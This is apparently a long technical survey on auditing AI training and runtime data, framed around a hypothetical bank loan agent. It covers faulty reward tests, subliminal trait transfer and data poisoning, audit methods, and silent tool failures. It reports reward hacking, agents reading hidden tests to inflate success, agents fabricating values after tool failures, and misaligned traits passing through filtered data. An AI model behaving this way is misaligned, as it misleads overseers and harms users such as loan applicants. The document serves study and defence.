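Having a model read each task without writing any fixes would take less work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compared a model judge with human labels. The judge's best F1 score was 0.95 for whether instructions were clear, but only 0.81 for whether the tests matched them. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's reading alone matched their final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks. That agreement is probably inflated, because the same models helped decide the verdicts.

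### What wrong scores do to training

Random mistakes in a test would mostly slow training down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a test by J, the share of correct solutions it passes minus the share of wrong solutions it passes. A test that passes 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out the simplest model of these errors, in which a J of 0.5 halves the training signal. The model being trained can still learn as long as J is above zero.

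Real tests tend to make the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to exploit that. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and built faults into the program that checked the answers. When the program rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker.

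Rewarding wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write fake code with a made-up result. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

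These faults were artificial. For real coding tasks, the most careful comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved on most of SWE-bench Verified and on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
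|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with stricter tests added | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing added 2.4 and 2.7 points. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain than every original run. Three runs per set is a small sample, and the benchmarks also contain faulty tests.

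Replacing never-solved tasks is a common shortcut that doesn't work, and the results suggest this is because it leaves in faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves. Those tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts in which scores differed. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups in training but only 0.9% of those with differing scores, so they wasted computing time but taught the model almost nothing.

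The evidence on whether stricter tests improve training is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter tests. The model trained with stricter tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350 steps. Each training setup was run only once. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit from stricter tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared loose and stricter tests on short Python problems, and Rajan reports a difference of only 0.20 points.

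How loose the tests were may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues chose tasks they knew had loose tests, whereas the tests Zhang and colleagues added covered 143 of 512 tasks and caught only a quarter of the wrong fixes. Their benchmarks may also accept the same kinds of wrong fix, which would hide any improvement.

Developers can't settle this by watching scores during training, because loose tests make training look more successful than it is. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with stricter tests mastered 29.0% of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9% with the original tests, but it did better on new tasks.

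### Filtering trajectories

Developers who train a model on demonstrations often keep only the trajectories that passed their tests. If a test is too loose, the model also learns from wrong solutions. Rajan measured how often this happens in public training sets. A model wrote a short program that ran each trajectory's fix and the reference fix on the same inputs. When the results differed on a case described in the issue, a model judged whether the trajectory's fix was wrong or harmlessly different.

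In SWE-smith, a set used to train an open coding agent, Rajan tested 873 trajectories whose fix differed from the reference. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result on a case from the issue. The first model's review found 6.9% to be wrong, and 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of two models' reviews. The rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled any of these cases, and the short test programs may have missed some differences.

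Tests added to catch wrong fixes can themselves be faulty. When Rajan had a model write such tests for a benchmark, 61.9% of them failed on the reference fix. Developers should therefore run every new test on a known correct solution before using it.

An agent can also reach a correct solution in a way that developers don't want to teach. Liu and colleagues found that an agent had looked up existing answers or read the hidden tests in 19 of 60 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which raised its apparent success rate from 50% to 65%. They prevented this by removing later versions of the code from the agent's environment and cutting off its internet access.

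Audits can continue while a model trains. *Avalon-M1* (2026) checked between 10,000 and 100,000 runs every one to three days, across 147 training environments. The checks looked for attempts to read the scoring program, crashes that had lost runs, and many runs with exactly the same score, which often means that a constant answer earns partial credit. For the three best runs in each environment, the audit also rebuilt the agent's work and checked what it actually did.

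### Labelling where a run went wrong

A pass or fail for a whole run doesn't show whether the individual steps were sound. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj et al., 2026) describes several agents that had to find out who owned a radio station and whether he was an actor. They answered correctly, but only after eight useless rounds of searching. One agent had also reasoned that the man was a software engineer, then reported that he was an actor. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep the whole run, including these faults, as a demonstration.

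Finer labels are harder to get right than safe-or-unsafe ones. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used models to generate 1,000 labelled trajectories. Every trajectory had a safe-or-unsafe label, and each unsafe one also had labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Two reviewers checked each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels but 165 of the finer ones, across 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories.

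Three other people then independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the corrected labels 84.7% of the time for the source of risk and for harm, but only 67.3% for the way the agent failed, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably about where one category ends and another begins. *ATBench* has no labels for individual steps.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labeled individual steps in 1,184 failed coding runs. For each run, two people marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median steps for these were 7, about 12 and about 16, respectively. The deciding error thus often comes well before the first visible sign of trouble, so someone who labels only the visible failure would mark the wrong step.

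Cohen's kappa between the two people was high, ranging from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

Agreement between people and models is lower. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with people who hadn't seen its answers, on about 225 trajectories from industrial maintenance. Both checked for claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role didn't support. In one run, an anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent still reported anomalies.

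The judge and the people agreed 78.6% of the time on whether a run had such a fault (kappa 0.46). When both found a fault, they named exactly the same types in only 58.2% of cases. The judge missed 15 of 19 logical errors and 10 of 13 references to things that didn't exist or hadn't happened. A developer could use a judge like this for a first pass, but not to decide which steps a model should learn from.

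In a test by Huang and colleagues, two models agreed with each other on 91% of answers, but the test covered only 22 answers, and the models may have made the same mistakes.

### The gap in tool-calling data

All the audits of training data described above concern code. There seems to be no comparable published error rate for training data in which agents call other tools, such as a bank's statement reader or a booking system.

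The closest evidence comes from test sets. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 358 tool-calling tasks from two benchmarks, had a model rewrite them and corrected the results by hand. They found calls based on a misreading of the starting situation, calls made without a necessary earlier call, and arguments in formats that the tool didn't accept. They don't report how many tasks had these errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a manual check of 20 generated tasks for diagnosing agents. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others had an unclear output format. With a sample of 20, the true share with either fault could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

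So if the bank trains its loan agent on tool-calling tasks, it can't use error rates from SWE-Gym or SWE-Bench Pro to estimate its own. It would have to draw a random sample of its own tasks and, for each one, write a correct solution that differs from the reference and a plausible wrong one. The task's test should accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one.

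## Finding traits hidden in training data written by models

Reading a random sample of examples can reveal faulty tests, but not a trait that no single example shows. Suppose the bank uses a language model that favours one employer to write 10,000 practice cases for its loan agent. The bank deletes every case that names the employer and checks the rest for accuracy. If the agent and the language model share a base model, training on the remaining cases may still make the agent favour that employer.

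Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published under a new title in 2026.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They call this distillation. The main experiment of Cloud and colleagues works like this:

1. Give a model a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
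2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student models named owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teacher models also passed on preferences through code. More worryingly, a teacher trained to be broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want, passed on its misalignment through mathematical reasoning and through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

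Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the subject of the data matters so little. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*: if teacher and student start from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. According to Madl (2026) in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the step is, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

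A toy model with two weights shows why. It multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, and the teacher's change to 1.2 and 0.9 when it acquires a trait. On inputs of 2 and 1, the teacher now gives 3.3 and the student gives 3. A small training step narrows this gap by raising the student's weights in proportion to the inputs, for example to 1.06 and 1.03. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between the two models' weights falls from 0.22 to 0.19. This distance falls for any inputs on which the two models' outputs differ, as long as the step is small.

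The theorem covers only the student's first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps may move the student in a different direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that this limit becomes a problem once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't establish that the student moves far enough to behave differently.

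The effect is fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with its model's default system prompt named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 13% of the time with no system prompt. The original model named them 9% of the time. An auditor who tests with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait.

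### Faithful paraphrases carry it too

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They had a model write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, then asked teacher models that favored a particular animal to paraphrase them faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal. They then trained each student model on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

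They also tried sentences that criticised the teacher's favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

| Animal | Rise in preference, unrelated sentences | Rise in preference, critical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
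| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same criticism showed no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. Distorted paraphrases probably don't explain it either, because a third model rejected only 1% to 2% of the accepted texts. The researchers read the rejected critical texts from animal-loving teachers and found nine that had softened or reversed the criticism.

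The study used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Only two of the five animals had a strong effect, and Gisler and colleagues chose those two for the critical sentences. Humans did not systematically check the paraphrases for fidelity. The results show that a strict content filter can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues saw transfer mainly between copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model processes text by computing internal numbers called activations. They found that the teacher's prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that training shifts the student's in a similar direction. A different model represents owls differently, so the same data has little effect on its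 output about owls.

Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually weak. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small models on number lists. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it had risen in those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
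|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. More students ended up above every control than chance alone would explain. Between different architectures, this happened in 774 runs, and chance would rarely produce more than 229. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so Nief and colleagues' finding that training all the weights prevents transfer doesn't hold in every case.

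Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which filtered text passed preferences to unrelated models. But Gisler and colleagues note that the text Draganov's team used still contained associations with the trait, so the student models may have learned it partly from the text's content.

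Filtering text helps even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" can still be too high. In tests of this method, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

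A teacher with a different base model therefore reduces the risk from written data without removing it.

### From animals to more serious traits

Researchers test for animal preferences because they are easy to count. But an answer of "owl" may show only that the student model is more likely to produce the word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such tests can't distinguish a preference from the concept behind it.

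There is less evidence on serious traits, but it supports the same conclusion. The original work tested misaligned teachers, and Madl tested sycophancy. Madl's training excluded words that mark agreement or correction, but the students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Another of Madl's tests excluded the name of a commercial entity that the teacher favoured. The student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level. In these two tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information about the teacher than its text does.

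Some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues took the average change that each teacher's prompt made to the activations, then added that change to the original model's activations while the model answered questions. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, this never made the model prefer the animal, and the students didn't acquire the preference either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students of prompted teachers did not learn a single direction in the models they tested, so the explanation may not hold generally.

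The experiments on animal preferences are good evidence that content filters can miss a trait, but we can infer little from them about how strongly other traits would transfer. Favouring one employer is fairly similar to favouring one animal or brand. A prejudice against applicants from certain districts is more complicated because it depends on details of each application, and none of these studies tested anything like it.

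### Where an audit can look

An auditor can look for a hidden trait in the text itself, in how a model responds to the text, or in how the model changes after training on it:

| Place to look | What the auditor needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The data | Before training |
| Activations | The data and the base model | Before training |
| Gradients | The data, the base model and a list of possible traits | Before training |
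| Weight updates | The base model and one or more trained students | After training |

#### Content

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, built four datasets that shifted models towards pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City, and filtered out visible references to these subjects. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o then found no such references in any of the datasets. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues also failed to detect the traits they studied, either with language-model judges or by showing a model many examples in its context.

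Content filters are worth running because they catch obvious cases, but they miss hidden traits too often for a clean result to be strong evidence that the data has none.

#### Activations

Wang and colleagues tried to predict a dataset's effect without training on it:

1. Run the base model on the examples and record its activations at the end of each one.
2. Average them.
3. Multiply the average by a scaling factor and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions.
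4. Count how often the answers show the bias.

The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed:

| Bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of change for three biases, though it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. It predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but training almost eliminated it. Wang and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, but an auditor can't tell which factor is best before training. The auditor would also have to think to ask about Reagan. The datasets consisted entirely of biased examples, and predicting the effect of a mixture with normal data would probably be harder.

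When Hadley and Gultepe compared average activations on number lists from biased and unbiased teachers, they found no trace of the animal.

#### Gradients

Gradients seem a more natural place to look, because they show how training would change the model. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients over each dataset. When they had biased the teacher by adding a direction to its activations, the average gradient pointed slightly in that direction, but they found nothing when they had used a system prompt instead. Even when the method worked, they had to know the right direction in advance, and they doubt that they would otherwise have recognised the signal.

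Madl measured the angle between a student's first training step and the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. This angle predicted transfer almost perfectly in a small image classifier, with an AUC of 0.997, but was unreliable in language models. In two model families, four audits failed to detect the sycophancy that Madl transferred.

#### Recovering the teacher's prompt

A more promising approach treats the dataset as the product of an unknown prompt and tries to recover it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, in theory, no other system prompt explains the data as well as the one the teacher used. Their method, SALVE, searches for it as follows:

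1. Replace the system prompt with a block of adjustable numbers, and tune these until the base model is as likely as possible to produce the dataset. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build up the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best explain the data when used as a real system prompt.

SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven standard prompt-search methods never named the right animal. SALVE also worked on datasets that did not change the student model, so a positive result shows that the data carries a trait, but some students trained on that data may not acquire it.

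The recovered prompts can contain invented material. For example, one that described sycophancy also included irrelevant remarks about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets they had built to carry a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a large dataset.

### STIFLE: looking for what every update has in common

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights of trained students. Their method, STIFLE, relies on a difference between traits and skills. A teacher that loves owls should leave a similar mark on everything it writes, but number lists and news summaries teach different skills. The method has four steps:

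1. Have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks.
2. Train a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The result is that dataset's weight update.
3. Average the updates. This cancels much of what is specific to one task, but the average may still point mostly towards shared skills.
4. Divide out what varies between datasets. Directions on which the updates disagree shrink, and the most consistent direction remains.

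The estimated trait direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average update and S is the matrix that describes how the updates vary around that average.

For example, say that four updates each have a trait part and a skill part:

| | Trait part | Skill part |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Dataset 4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 5 |
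| Variance | 0.01 | 5 |
| Average ÷ variance | 100 | 1 |

The average update points more towards the skill than the trait, by 5 to 1, but after the division the result points towards the trait by 100 to 1. The auditor doesn't know beforehand which direction is the trait, but the matrix calculation applies the same division to all directions at once.

Egan and colleagues prove that this finds the trait under three assumptions:

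- The trait appears in every update, and more consistently than any skill does.
- The trait isn't needed for the tasks, so datasets that teach more of a skill don't also carry more of the trait.
- The datasets are varied enough for their task-specific parts to cancel out.

STIFLE was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names and minerals, code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. For each animal preference, the method estimated the trait direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the update for the tenth. In the highlighted results, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, some amount of subtraction removed the preference and left task performance intact.

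STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. A habit that affects all of a teacher's writing, such as brevity, might look as consistent as a hidden trait. A person therefore has to interpret the result, and Egan and colleagues suggest exaggerating the change to see its effect. When they subtracted about five to eight times the original amount, the model began naming the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and even named it as its least favourite. At larger amounts, its answers became incoherent.

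The tests used one base model and one small LoRA size, and the animal preferences came from the same system prompt in every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations might violate the first assumption, and Egan and colleagues leave this for future work. STIFLE also requires several datasets that are known to come from the same teacher, so it is of little use to a bank that bought mixed data without records of who or what wrote it.

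*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes another way to read a trait from a student's LoRA update. The method compares the update with the base model's directions for particular words, and doesn't need the training data.

### Finding the suspect examples

Once auditors suspect a particular trait, they can look for the examples that carry it. For preference data, Aden-Ali and colleagues devised a score called Logit-Linear Selection. It uses the ratio of a model's probability of writing the preferred answer to its probability of writing the rejected one. The score is the increase in the logarithm of this ratio when the model is given a prompt that describes the trait, adjusted for length.

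Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. When it is instructed to always agree with the user, it assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one. The pair's score before adjustment is log 2, or about 0.69, which means the pair leans towards sycophancy.

Hu and colleagues used such scores to select 25,000 pairs from a real collection of 740,000. Training on them increased sycophancy or misalignment more than training on random pairs did, including in four models unrelated to the one used to calculate the scores. The audits of preference data described earlier look for features that a reader can see, such as length or lists, whereas the pairs selected by score can seem unrelated to the trait. An auditor could use the same scores to decide which pairs to inspect or remove, but would first have to name the trait, which SALVE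 could help with. On most of the models Hu and colleagues tried, at least one of three SALVE runs on the selected pairs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while runs on random pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect in teacher-written text to a small share of tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these tokens from training eliminates the effect. Finding the tokens also requires some idea of which preferences to compare.

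A supplier of training data could plant a trait using examples that look harmless individually. Draganov and colleagues found that planted data can survive defences applied only to the data. Traits that appear only in particular circumstances are the hardest to find, because an ordinary test may never create those circumstances. Buyers can reduce the risk by recording who supplied each batch, keeping batches separate, and comparing a model trained on a new batch with one trained without it.

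### Checking the teacher and the finished model

Because data audits are unreliable, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the data's provenance and testing the teacher model directly. In many of these experiments, the trait came from a short system prompt, so a developer who had stored that prompt with the data could have found the trait by reading it. If the trait comes from the teacher's own training, developers have to test the teacher for it.

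Hidden traits are difficult to test for when nobody knows what to ask. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) address this by comparing a suspect model with the base model it came from. They attach a small trainable component to the base model and train the component to imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated prompts. It is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it tends to pick up the strongest consistent one and exaggerate it. An automated auditor then questions the modified base model.

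In tests by Talaei and colleagues, this raised the share of sessions in which the auditor found a hidden preference for owls from 37% to 70%, and for the drink Fanta from 33% to 100%. Larger components worked less well. They had planted both preferences by training a model to imitate a prompted copy of itself, and they think the small component works well partly because it resembles a prompt. It may do worse on traits that arose in other ways.

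The finished model also needs testing in the form people will use, because companies often compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave a model a hidden preference for pandas. At 16 bits, the model named pandas about 55% of the time. One method of compression to 4 bits raised this to 64%, and another lowered it to 29%. Compression had much less effect on preferences learned from text that openly praised pandas.

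The bank should record which model wrote each practice case, that model's base model and the prompt it was given. Using a model with a different base model from the agent's would be safer. If the bank instead trains the agent on the agent's own logs, teacher and student share a base model, which is when traits transfer most strongly. Before using the agent, the bank should test it on pairs of applications that differ only in employer or district, with the same system prompt and compression it will have in use.

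## Checking the form, source and truth of data retrieved at runtime

Testing an agent before use doesn't protect it from bad data that arrives later. A salary may be out of date or in the wrong currency, a search may return only its first page of results, and a web page may be wrong. An applicant can be refused a loan because of such an error, even if nobody intended harm.

Silent failures are the hardest errors to notice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns a result that is incomplete, altered or otherwise inadequate for the task, with nothing disclosing the problem to the agent or the user.

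### How often agents accept wrong results

Agents respond to error messages much more reliably than to wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks, inserting at most one fault per run. The agents treated an explicit error, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3% of runs, and a wrong but correctly formatted value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, so some of that 58.8% probably had nothing to do with the wrong value.

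Labelling tool failures clearly helps stop agents from making up answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports confident made-up answers in 6% to 26% of runs with faults, and traces them to agents accepting faulty data when they first saw it.

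Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced correct information in tool results with plausible errors and counted how often 14 models repeated the error in their final answers:

| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by a subagent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

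For example, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Stronger models also made this kind of mistake in a smaller search test, where GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false answers.

When two Qwen models repeated a false number from the code executor, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an error included a warning to the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when a tool supplied them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output.

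A single error may do less damage than a persistent one. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that Mittal altered one tool output in runs that had otherwise succeeded. In most of these runs the agent recovered, often without acknowledging the error.

### A check, step by step

The harness can check each result before adding it to the context. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

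1. **Parse the result against a schema**, which lists the required fields and their types. The schema should distinguish a count of zero from a missing count.
2. **Test ranges and units.** A monthly salary of 38,000 may really be an annual one. Comparing fields helps, since twelve monthly salaries should roughly match the annual figure.
3. **Test freshness.** The relevant date is when someone last confirmed the fact, which may be long before the agent downloaded it. An address can stay valid for years, but an account balance can't.
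4. **Record provenance**: the tool, the exact request, the time and the original source.
5. **Rate the source** for this kind of fact. An employer's website is a good source for its address but a weaker one for its finances.
6. **Compare the result** with an independent source or a second query that should give a consistent answer.
7. **Accept the result, withhold it, or pass it on with a warning.**

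Suppose the loan agent wants to know how many monthly payments an applicant has missed in the past year. The documentation for the bank's payment service calls the date filter `since`, but its real name is `from_date`. The service ignores the unknown filter and counts her missed payments over ten years:

```
Request:  /missed-payments?customer=4417&since=2025-12-01
Result:   {"status": "ok", "count": 7}
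```

The correct count is 1. Most of the checks accept the wrong one:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Schema | Passes, because the count is a whole number |
| Range | Passes, because up to 12 missed payments are possible in a year |
| Freshness | Passes, because the service has just read the live records |
| Provenance | Passes, though the log now holds the misnamed filter |
| Source rating | Passes, because the bank's own records are usually reliable |
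| Comparison | Fails |

The harness could make the comparison in several ways. It could check the request against the service's published list of filters, which doesn't include `since`. It could change the date to next year, when the count should be zero, and see that it is still 7. Or it could use a rule that holds for any correct count:

payments missed since December 2025 + payments missed before then = all missed payments

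The correct figures are 1 and 6, which add up to the total of 7. A service that ignores the date returns 7 for all three, so the first two add up to 14 instead of 7. The applicant's bank statements might also reveal the error if they cover the whole year.

Such faults are common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces that let programs request data). Ten ignored at least one plausible but misnamed filter and reported success. One gene database returned a count of 37,885 instead of 1,567, and a protein database returned 55,460 instead of 666. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs that could be tested for page limits, six shortened long pages without reporting an error.

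Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A list of valid filter names can't catch typing errors in values, but either changing the value or applying the addition rule flagged all 15 such cases, with no false alarms on the correct versions.

A correct count can fail these checks if some missed payments have no recorded date, because those payments belong to neither half of the sum. It can also fail if live data changes between the request and the check. The checks can miss faults that affect every query in the same way. For example, if a search for "sales" also counts "salesroom", the sums still add up.

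### Accept, warn or withhold

Dip and colleagues built these checks into a harness called SilentGuard. It accepts a result that passes and repeats the call if the result fails. If the second result also fails an exact check, such as the addition rule, the harness withholds the figure. Other checks come from patterns in past results and may be wrong, so if the second result fails one of those, the harness normally shows the figure with a warning.

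SilentGuard estimates a learned pattern's false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct results that fitted the pattern. It withholds a figure only if this rate is at most 1%, so the pattern needs at least 98 correct examples.

To compare responses, they gave seven open-weight models counting tasks in which the fault persisted throughout the run:

| Harness response | Average share of wrong answers | Range across models |
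|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Figure withheld | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

A warning alone had almost no effect. A separate model that judged the results with help from the consistency checks flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but the agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

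Withholding the figure prevents wrong answers mostly because the agent then leaves the question unanswered. Correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs had faults, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. For loan decisions, sending the unanswered cases to a person seems clearly better than accepting more wrong answers.

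An agent can sometimes recover if the check shows how to correct the request. When the researchers gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one wrong filter name, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from checking the filter names, probably because the error message listed the valid names.

Leaving the check to the model, even a strong one, is risky. Without a check, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs. When prompted to run the consistency check themselves, they gave wrong answers 4.5% of the time, but their accuracy on tasks without faults dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell to 0.5% and accuracy on tasks without faults was 98.1%.

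The low error rates apply to faults the checks can detect. On six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% but also halved the number of correct answers.

### Weighing sources that disagree

An agent can rarely check a web page with an exact rule like the one for counts, so it has to weigh what it reads against other sources and against the answer the model would give without the page.

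The Bayes factors in Sharma's proxy test can also be used to weigh sources. Suppose the model is 90% confident that an applicant's employer is still trading, so the odds that it has closed are 1 to 9. A web page then reports that it has closed. If such pages are right 80% of the time, both for businesses that have closed and for those still trading, the report multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, a 31% chance that the employer has closed. A second, independent page that is equally reliable and also reports the closure raises the odds to 16 to 9, a 64% chance. A page that is right only 60% of the time would multiply the odds by just 1.5.

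The model's starting confidence should be lower for facts that change quickly, because the employer may have closed after the model's training ended.

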